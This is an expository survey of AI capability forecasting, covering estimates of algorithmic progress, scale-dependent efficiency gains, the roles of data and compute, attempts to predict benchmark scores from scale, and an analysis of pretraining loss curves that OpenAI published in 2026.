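In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimated algorithmic progress without formulas of this kind. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with a capability index from the company Artificial Analysis, which averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index (5, 10, 15 and so on), he listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The slope of the line shows how fast the compute needed to reach that level falls.

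Across models from 2023 to 2025, the median slope was a 16-fold reduction a year. A weighted average, with weights that Scher chose by judgement, gave about 60-fold. Scher puts little trust in either figure because the individual slopes ranged from twofold a year at one level to 30,000-fold at another. His own estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

A single inefficient model can distort a slope. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach one of the levels, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, though algorithms had not become ten times better in that week. A critic in the comments suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B explained the whole result. Scher removed both, which lowered the weighted average to 44 but left the median at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought the method overstated progress,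 because later models are better prepared for benchmarks and often reason for longer, but agreed that threefold was too low for catching up. Scher predicted that the compute needed to match one 2025 DeepSeek model would fall 20-fold within a year, and the critic predicted about 13-fold.

| Estimate | What the compared models have in common | Models included | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
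| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on fixed texts | Published models, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability score | The most capable models, excluding distilled ones | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | Level on a benchmark index | The cheapest model so far at each level, 2023 to 2025 | 16 or 60 | 2 to 200 |

### Why catching up is faster than leading

Scher's figure is higher partly because later developers have advantages the first one lacked. They know that the capability is possible, may know how others achieved it, and can train on the output of a stronger model, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from and took 3% of the compute to train. But estimates of the smaller model's training compute leave out the compute needed to train the larger model first. Epoch AI points out that distillation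 reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't allow a developer to reach higher ones with the same amount of compute.

Forecasting a capability that no system has yet requires knowing the rate of progress at the frontier, meaning how much further better algorithms take the leading developers on a given budget. Measuring this rate directly would require training a very large model with old methods, which developers have little reason to do. The two studies by Ho and colleagues try to estimate it statistically. Scher measured catch-up, which helps predict how soon smaller companies or hostile groups could afford an existing capability.

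Using the wrong rate of algorithmic progress can shift a forecast by years. If a threshold requires ten million times today's effective compute and physical compute grows fourfold a year, the wait is 6.5 years with threefold annual algorithmic progress, 5.1 years with sixfold and 2.9 years with 60-fold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on whether governments could still restrain AI development, gives a single range of "3× to 60× per year". This does little harm there because the paper is mainly about others reaching a dangerous level cheaply, but it would be a mistake to use the whole range in an AGI forecast.

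Estimates with similar values can also measure different quantities. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three well-known estimates with halving times of 6 to 8 months. Two are for the compute needed for training and the third is for the cost of running a finished model, so the three do not all confirm one another.

Ho's own best guess is now that algorithmic efficiency, including gains from training after pretraining, grows about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. He finds it hard to believe that DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, is a million times as efficient, as that rate implies, because the two designs are not very different.

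### Gains that grow with compute

The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implied that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind this gain. The team, based mainly at MIT, ran ablation experiments, in which researchers undo one improvement at a time and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same loss.

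Most improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. The baseline was the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and was standard before the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Replacing it with a fully modern Transformer made small models 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separately measured gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for sparse models, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raised the total to about 76, leaving a 290-fold gap to the 22,000 figure.

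The team then looked for the missing gains at larger scales. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, the largest with 20 to 30 million parameters, and found that the Transformer's loss fell faster with compute. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a fairly high loss, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower loss, which takes more compute. The modern Transformer's curve was nearly parallel to that of a Transformer without the main refinements made since 2017, so those refinements gave about the same efficiency gain at every scale they tested.

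The algebra behind this is short. Suppose that the loss above the floor is proportional to 1 / C^α, and that a new algorithm has a larger α than the old one. The new algorithm's efficiency gain is then proportional to

C^(1 − α_old / α_new)

which grows with compute. If the two exponents are equal, the gain is constant.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to Transformers gave a 352-fold gain. Training on more text for a given model size, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, gave another 3.7-fold, and improvements that did not depend on scale gave 2.6-fold. Together these multiply to a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two gains, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. For someone limited to 10^16 FLOP throughout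 the period, algorithms might have improved only 20-fold.

Davidson illustrates the problem with invented figures. Suppose sparse models are 1.1 times as efficient as ordinary ones at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A developer that adopts them and stays at 10^20 FLOP saves 9% of its compute. One that scales up to 10^25 saves 75% without discovering anything else. A researcher who compared the second developer's models over the years would see steady algorithmic progress, even though all the gains after the switch to sparse models came from buying more chips.

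The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large sparse Transformers. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but is always twice that of ordinary Transformers.

### How firm the evidence on scale is

According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the result for 2023 extrapolates a curve by about five orders of magnitude. Over that range, small errors in the exponents have a large effect. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction and found that the two scale-dependent gains still made up most of the total. They also acknowledge that few people have studied how best to train LSTMs at scale, and that better settings might narrow the gap.

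Other work supports the general idea. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* had already sorted algorithms into those that depend on compute and those that don't, partly by noting which appeared only in the largest models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Sanderson and colleagues (2025) that the Transformer improved efficiency by 20 to 50 times at around 10^19 FLOP. Ho and colleagues (2024) tested formulas in which the exponents could change. These predicted almost as well as the chosen formula, so the historical record was not enough to determine whether the exponents do change. A researcher who worked on GPT-4.5 also said that many ideas look good in small tests and fail in large ones.

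A gain that depends on scale can remain even if compute stops growing. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer already provided an efficiency gain of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. A future invention of that importance would help even a developer with a fixed compute budget, though less than one whose budget kept growing.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case. The usual model sets capability equal to A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. The alternative is

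capability = min(A, T) × T

in which better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, further improvements are useless until the developer has more compute, and doubling the compute then quadruples capability. The paper also suggests a less discouraging explanation for the evidence. Researchers may have produced algorithms that favour large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped, they might look for methods that work at a fixed scale and find more of them than the past record suggests.

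### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought addresses the objection in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). He asks whether AI systems that do AI research could make very rapid progress with a nearly fixed stock of chips. The answer depends partly on estimates of algorithmic progress. Davidson accepts that scale-dependence inflates these estimates but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably compare their newest algorithms with recent ones rather than with those of a decade ago.

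In another of his invented examples, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one in 2026, using new algorithms and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Its scaling curve for the 2025 algorithms shows that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of growing compute, it should instead test the new algorithms at the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that result, the gain is 2.5-fold.

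The correction is modest because compute only tripled between the two models, and it would be smaller if the company made the comparison every few months. The recent baseline also keeps the correction small. The 2025 algorithms already include the Transformer, so its gains from scale no longer count as new progress.

Davidson is guessing at how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the figures that would settle the question. His argument also has little effect on the historical estimates, which compare models over many years of growing compute. But even a small correction compounds if compute stays fixed for long. After five years, a 3.3-fold yearly gain amounts to about 400-fold, compared with about 100-fold for a 2.5-fold yearly gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats scale-dependence as only weak evidence against projecting past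 progress forward.

### Better algorithms or better data

All these estimates attribute to algorithms any gains that compute doesn't explain, including those from better training data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2025) that this makes the term "algorithmic progress" misleading. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages. They now filter heavily, choose the mixture carefully and add synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. They also pay for data, and the data company Surge AI had over $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

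In small experiments, changing the training data alone can make training noticeably more efficient, without any new algorithm. *AutoData* (2026) describes a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed score as quickly as possible. Switching from one filtered web collection to a newer one cut the time by about 27%, equivalent to a 1.4-fold gain in efficiency.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han tested the idea more broadly. They combined model designs ranging from GPT-2 to the much newer OLMo-2 with datasets ranging from OpenWebText (2019, about 9 billion tokens) to UltraFineWeb (2025), which is far larger and uses a trained classifier to select useful text. Data accounted for most of the improvement, but they warn that it would be naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less.

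Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from data at no more than threefold. They base this on a 2024 study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other, although that study claimed a tenfold gain for its own new dataset. They ran no data experiments of their own, partly because loss depends on the text used to measure it, which makes datasets hard to compare. Epoch AI suspects that both data and scale played a large part. It notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains that depend on scale.

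Millidge concedes that algorithms have begun to contribute more. He points to reinforcement learning, the new optimiser Muon, and new designs from DeepSeek and Google. Reinforcement learning still depends partly on data, since it started to work once pretrained models were good enough to solve some problems by chance.

The source of an efficiency gain affects how long it can last. Filtering yields less once a developer has removed the bad text and chosen the best. Synthetic data can extend the gain further, mainly where software can check the answers. A forecast that extends data growth and algorithmic progress as separate trends may also count some improvements twice.

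### Whether compute and algorithms can be multiplied

Multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency is a safe way to summarize past progress, because researchers calculate efficiency as the progress that compute does not explain. In a forecast, however, it implies that each factor would keep growing at its own rate regardless of the other. Researchers cannot confirm this from historical data, because compute and algorithms improved together. Ho and colleagues (2025) assumed that efficiency gains were the same at every scale because they lacked the data to test this.

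The table shows when the assumption matters. It gives the time needed for a thousandfold increase in effective compute, first if training compute grows fourfold a year and then if it doesn't grow.

| Basis for algorithmic progress | Yearly gain while compute grows | Years needed | Yearly gain at constant compute | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent of compute | 3 | 2.8 | 3 | 6.3 |
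| Davidson's invented example | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 25 |

The three assumptions give dates within about six months of each other if compute keeps growing, but almost two decades apart if it stops. The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for a large developer, because its rate at constant compute comes from a budget of 10^16 FLOP, where Transformers have little advantage. But Davidson's figures are invented, and no one has published a measurement at the frontier.

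Multiplying the growth rates of compute and algorithmic efficiency is therefore reasonable for a forecast of a few years in which compute grows about as fast as it did when researchers measured algorithmic progress. A forecast in which compute growth slows, whether from a lack of money, power or chips or from deliberate limits, should also assume slower algorithmic progress. Nobody knows how much slower, so such a forecast needs a range of dates that includes much later ones.

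## Studies that predict benchmark scores from scale

Even with perfect forecasts of compute, algorithms and loss, researchers can predict when a model will reach a capability threshold only if compute or loss predicts performance on tasks. They test this by fitting a curve to the benchmark scores of weaker models and checking whether the scores of stronger models fall on it.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

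In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases in which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models. On a test of simple arithmetic, for instance, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, while Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23 FLOP.

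A chance-level score on a benchmark can mislead a forecaster about whether more compute will help. GPT-3, trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Google's PaLM kept the same general design and later beat chance with about eight times the compute.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps could be a "mirage" created by the scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts their argument that an all-or-nothing score can jump while the underlying skill improves smoothly, and that a score with partial credit would show this. If a task has ten steps that must all be right, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^10.

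| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

Per-step accuracy rises by 15 points from each row to the next, but the last rise adds 49 points to the score for the whole task. Small test sets make the jump look even sharper. A model that gets half the steps right completes only 0.1% of whole tasks, so it has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 problems.

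Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six of their tasks, they found that loss on the correct answers improved while the scores were still flat. But they also saw jumps on classification tasks, which have no chain of steps to get right, and they could not predict from the improving loss when the scores would rise. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two exam-style benchmarks with continuous measures and still found a turning point once loss had fallen far enough.

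The scoring argument explains some jumps, but they still matter, because an employer who needs a finished program gets little from one with nine correct steps out of ten. Forecasters can instead track the success rate on single steps, if they can measure it, but small errors in predicting that rate compound over the whole task. If they predict 95% per step and the true rate is 93%, their forecast for a ten-step task will be 60% when the true figure is 48%.

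### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Many benchmarks are multiple choice, which breaks the link with loss in another way. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation from loss to score for five model families on twelve benchmarks. It has three stages:

1. The model gives the correct answer some probability, out of everything it could write next.
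2. The scoring software discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.
3. The model gets the point if the correct option has the highest probability.

For every question, the team measured how closely the result at each stage correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage. That share fell to about 40% after the second stage, and the third stage weakened the correlations further.

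The cause is the probability the model gives to wrong options, which loss does not take into account. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model gets the question right. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it gets the question wrong.

Loss can therefore improve while the test score gets worse. Suppose a small model assigns a probability of 4% to the correct answer and 3% to the most likely wrong option, with nearly all the rest going to text that is not among the options. It gets the question right. A larger model has learned what plausible answers look like and assigns the same two options 40% and 50%. Its loss on the correct answer is 0.9, down from 3.2 for the small model, but it gets the question wrong.

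Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together with compute, but for a given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude. These variations do not cancel out over many questions, and partial-credit scoring did not restore predictability, which counts against the simplest version of the mirage argument. The researchers suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but leave open whether that would work.

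### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI made one of the few public predictions of a frontier model's score before its training had finished. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast for HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI fitted the formula

−(average of log pass rate) = a × C^(−k)

where C is training compute, and a and k are fitted constants. Taking logarithms makes progress visible while pass rates are still low. A rise from 0.1% to 1% counts for as much as one from 10% to 100%.

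The method works only if every model in the fit solves each problem at least occasionally. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. OpenAI reports that its predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as accurate for most of the others, but it does not quantify the error. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

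This is good evidence that a developer who controls the training recipe can forecast some coding scores across a thousandfold increase in compute. It provides little evidence about problems that small models never solve, which are the ones that matter for a new ability. OpenAI also describes a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which earlier models did worse as they got larger. GPT-4 reversed this trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

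### Predicting tasks from loss

Models with the same pretraining loss tend to perform similarly on tasks even when their sizes differ, so some researchers predict scores from loss rather than compute. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported such predictions. Scores closely followed a simple formula on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

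The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. On one reading test, models trained on the web collection RedPajama seemed to improve faster than models trained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the order reversed. They then compared two research groups' results on ten shared tasks, and the trends clearly differed on three. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one group's experiments and followed a clean curve in the other's.

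Some of this irregularity comes from limited data. One task seemed to have no trend in one study because the models covered too narrow a range of loss, but the trend appeared in the study with a wider range. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may overcome the problem.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tried to predict benchmark scores with a neural network instead of a fixed formula. The network learned how scores change during training from the records of openly available models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for conventional S-curves. Even the S-curves' error is small, so scores on a task without a clean scaling law can still be fairly predictable a short way ahead.

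### Predicting one test from others

Developers also differ in how much ability they get from a given amount of compute, which makes scores harder to predict. To address this, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used a measure of general ability as an intermediate step between compute and the score they wanted to predict. They examined the standard test results of 77 public models from 21 families to find the combinations of scores that captured most of the differences between models. One combination captured nearly 80% of the variation, and three captured about 97%.

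In a simplified form with one measure of ability, S, their method uses two formulas:

S = θ × log(C) + ν

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β × S + α)))

The constants θ and ν differ between model families, while β and α describe the task and are the same for every family, so researchers can estimate β and α by combining data from different developers' models.

The team fitted these curves to 47 models trained with up to 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, using four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, and tested the predictions on 30 stronger models. With so many models plotted, the supposed jumps became steep but smooth S-curves. The team could often use models that scored only slightly above chance to predict where scores would rise. Predictions from training compute alone were much less accurate.

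Ruan and colleagues also published their curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions remained accurate. The same approach used results from clearly weaker models to predict GPT-4's results on two benchmarks for agents (systems that act over many steps).

The method can't predict on its own when a capability will arrive, though, because a researcher has to test a model on ordinary benchmarks before calculating S, and nobody can yet test a model from 2030. The study shows that abilities rise together, so scores on one test predict scores on another well, but a forecaster still has to predict general ability itself.

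### Forecasts for early 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, addressed this by trying release date as well as compute as a predictor. They compared six methods. Two predicted a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, then converted it into a benchmark score with an S-curve. That measure was either the main combination of test scores that Ruan and colleagues had used or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one.

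The team backtested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks by fitting each method to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The table shows the root-mean-square error, in percentage points, for the best models of each period. This measure of typical error gives large misses extra weight.

| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
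| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined test scores | 10.5 | 8.2 |

When the forecast used an intermediate step, release date was a better predictor than compute, probably because the date also captures algorithmic progress. The best method in this comparison was therefore a trend over time, which does not directly use a scaling law. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the backtest provides little evidence about errors over several years.

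For their actual forecasts, the team predicted Elo rating from date, then benchmark score from Elo rating, because Elo ratings were available for nearly all leading models. They chose three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes reported faults in real software; Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks; and RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering and where a score of 1 matches a human expert.

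An agent's benchmark score depends heavily on the system built around the model. With a simple set of tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public system built on the same model solved 62.2%. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made separate forecasts for simple agents and for the best public ones.

| Benchmark | Simple agent, January 2026 | Best public agent, January 2026 | Predicted date of a high score, with 95% interval |
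|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates in the last column are for the best public agents, except on RE-Bench. For simple agents, the forecast date for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified was January 2028, almost two years later.

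The forecast of 87% was probably too high, partly because of faults in the test. Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified describes an audit of the benchmark that OpenAI published in February 2026. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the 500 problems, so a model that solved every problem correctly might score only about 84%. Models did not often fail the other 72% of the set, which suggests that the best honest scores at the time were between 72% and 84%.

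That range is below the forecast for the best agents and well above the 54% forecast for simple ones, though testing the lower forecast fairly would require the same simple tools. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which can raise a score without any gain in skill. Pimpale and colleagues fitted an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, but the real ceiling was lower. The miss is therefore weak evidence that progress in coding was slower than they expected.

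Their other forecasts are harder to judge. The interval for expert-level performance on RE-Bench spans nearly eight years, so almost any outcome in 2026 would fit it. The team also expected their forecasts to be too cautious if models began to reason for much longer before answering, which their method did not account for.

### Forecasting from models that score near zero

More recent work tries to extract information from models that fail a test almost completely. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models hints by showing them the first part of a worked answer, showing them the whole answer with some words hidden, or letting a stronger model influence their choice of words. Weak models then solved some of the problems, and their scores rose smoothly with the size of the hint.

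Leaving aside limits at the top and bottom, the team's formula is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₁ × log₁₀(C) + b₂ × H + b₃)))

where H is the size of the hint. The formula treats hints and compute as interchangeable at a fixed rate. If b₁ were 2 and b₂ were 8, raising the hint by 0.25 would help as much as ten times the compute. The researchers fit the formula to small models with many sizes of hint, then set H to zero to predict a large model's score without help.

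The main test used Delphi, a series of models that all follow one training recipe. The method used models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP to predict how a model trained with 10^23 FLOP would score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The prediction was within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same models predicted a score 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the method's median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard method. In the most extreme case, the standard method predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%.

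A thousandfold increase in compute takes more than four years at fivefold growth a year, so this is a substantial extrapolation. But the test kept the recipe fixed, and developers will change their recipes several times in four years. The result also relied on training several copies of most models from different random starting points. With only one copy of each, the average error of the method behind the Delphi forecast rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Van Adrichem and colleagues add that hints require problems with verified worked solutions, which will become harder to write for frontier tasks.

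### Averages and named abilities

In 2024, David Owen studied how well compute predicts scores on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. According to Pimpale and colleagues, he could predict the combined score but not scores on individual tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a similar finding by Gadre and colleagues, who got clearer trends by averaging dozens of benchmarks.

An invented example shows why an average score can be much easier to predict than performance on a single task. Suppose that models learn each of 100 tasks abruptly, at levels of compute spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a 100,000-fold range. Every tenfold increase in compute then adds about 20 tasks, so the average rises in a nearly straight line. If compute grows fourfold a year, covering the whole range takes 8.3 years. A forecaster can predict the average quite well throughout that period, but can't tell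 from the line when models will learn a particular task, which could happen at any point in the 8.3 years.

Whether a model acquires a particular ability depends partly on chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues in which models of the same size either solved a task reliably or failed it completely, depending on the random numbers at the start of training. Larger models succeeded more often, so for such abilities compute determines a probability of success rather than a threshold. The paper's own experiments, on models with 14 to 410 million parameters, link sudden gains in ability to the moment when a model learns which earlier words to attend to. Training after pretraining makes results vary more, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies that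 found large differences between models with similar compute.

Researchers can sometimes predict when a model will gain a specific ability by examining its internal components. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) followed 30 small language models with identical settings as they learned to continue repeated patterns. A simpler component must form before this ability appears, and the time it formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models gained the ability (rank correlation 0.977). The component typically formed 975 training steps before the ability appeared, about 15% of the run. Training loss predicted the order equally well, but only 50 steps ahead.

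In an artificial language designed to mislead this method, the simpler component gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the ability could not develop. A stricter rule that combined several parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms. The approach works only when researchers already know what precedes an ability, which they don't for writing software or planning research. Even a reliable warning would come during a training run, too late for a forecast years ahead.

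Capability thresholds are more like named abilities than average scores. An automated coder has to do every part of the job, so it arrives only when AI has acquired the last necessary skill. If all 100 tasks in the example were necessary, the average would reach 90% about ten months before AI could do the final task. A forecaster who treated 90% as the threshold would be about ten months early, or years early if one necessary skill took far more compute than the rest.

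## Pretraining loss curves published by OpenAI and Anthropic

Forecasters need a measure of general ability, and pretraining loss is a natural candidate because developers track it for every model and the loss formula relates it to compute. Developers have usually kept the figures secret, so outsiders knew how loss behaves in small-model experiments but not how it had changed at the frontier. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the first record of loss across several generations of frontier models, and Anthropic followed on 4 December.

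### Thirteen models tested on one body of code

OpenAI's series covers 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. After pretraining each model, the company measured its loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which was excluded from the training data. A loss of 0.99 means the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 37% on average (the geometric mean, e^−0.99), and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 corresponds to only 14%, but its test text was mostly ordinary writing, which is harder to predict than code. Losses on different test sets are weak evidence of which model is better.

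The table gives the levels that Pachocki singles out and the abilities he ties to them.

| Loss | Model | Average probability of the correct token | Associated abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Later models | Over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Probably GPT-6.2 Astra | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
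| 0.68 to 0.70 | Future models | About 50% | New abilities, not yet known |

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* describes the episode behind the 0.76 row. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year. After an upgrade to a model at about 0.76, answers to old problems began appearing one after another in a single Slack thread.

Pachocki stresses that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. A forecaster can't use the table to find the loss at which an automated coder would arrive, because each row was recorded only after the ability had appeared.

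Models with the same loss can also differ greatly in capability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. In between, OpenAI had trained its models to reason at length, and they had become far more capable. Mint reports that Pachocki lists one weakness of the measure as the fact that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's capability without lowering its loss. The 0.91 row therefore fits both the original GPT-4 and, roughly, a leading reasoning model of late 2025.

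### A sevenfold acceleration in 2026

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's analysis of the series, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They plotted each model's loss against its release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased OpenAI model that appears on their chart.

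The slower rate, 0.022 a year, is an average over two very different periods at OpenAI. Between GPT-3.5, from 2022, and GPT-4, from March 2023, the loss fell by 0.08, or at least 0.065 a year, which is about three times the fitted rate. It then hardly moved until the end of 2025, when it began to fall quickly again. The factor of seven comes from comparing this second fast period with an average dominated by the plateau.

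The faster rate of 0.156 a year is based on a handful of models released over the nine months from February to November 2026, and amounts to a fall of about 0.12 over that period. Using release dates adds some uncertainty. If OpenAI shortened the time between finishing a model and releasing it, the loss would fall faster by release date than by training date, even if research continued at the same pace.

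### Could the break be an artefact?

Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI admits it held back only a small amount of data.

A small test set makes each figure less certain. But all 13 models were tested on the same code, so an unusually easy or hard sample would shift all their losses in the same direction and leave the trend mostly unchanged. A larger concern is that the sample comes from one company's code. If later models were trained on more code, or on code written in a similar style, they would predict the sample better without improving as much at everything else. According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki accepts that scores on code are a weak guide to how capable early models like GPT-2 and GPT-3 were overall.

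OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, from cl100k in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to o200k in GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this change. The newer tokenizer has a larger dictionary, so it can cover the same file with fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict.

Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss on them is 0.91, for a total loss of 910. If the new tokenizer splits the same file into 900 tokens, an equally good model still has a total loss of 910, but its average rises to 1.01. A model with a total loss 10% lower would average 0.91, so a chart of loss per token would show no progress. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the problem.

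An uncorrected switch could have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the plateau look flatter than it was and exaggerating the contrast with 2026. But OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, so this switch can't explain a steep fall that began almost two years later. The fall could be an artefact only if something else about the measurement changed in early 2026.

### Delayed scaling and stored-up research

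The pseudonymous LessWrong user gw thinks public information explains most of the break. *gw's Shortform* (2026) starts from the claim, which gw treats as common knowledge, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model known as Spud followed around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

gw guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, produced the company's best-known mathematical result, and that it followed Spud by five or six months. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs last three to four months, so OpenAI would have had time for a few overlapping runs of increasing size. On this account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and used chips it had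 accumulated in the meantime. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat, without claiming to know that it happened, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

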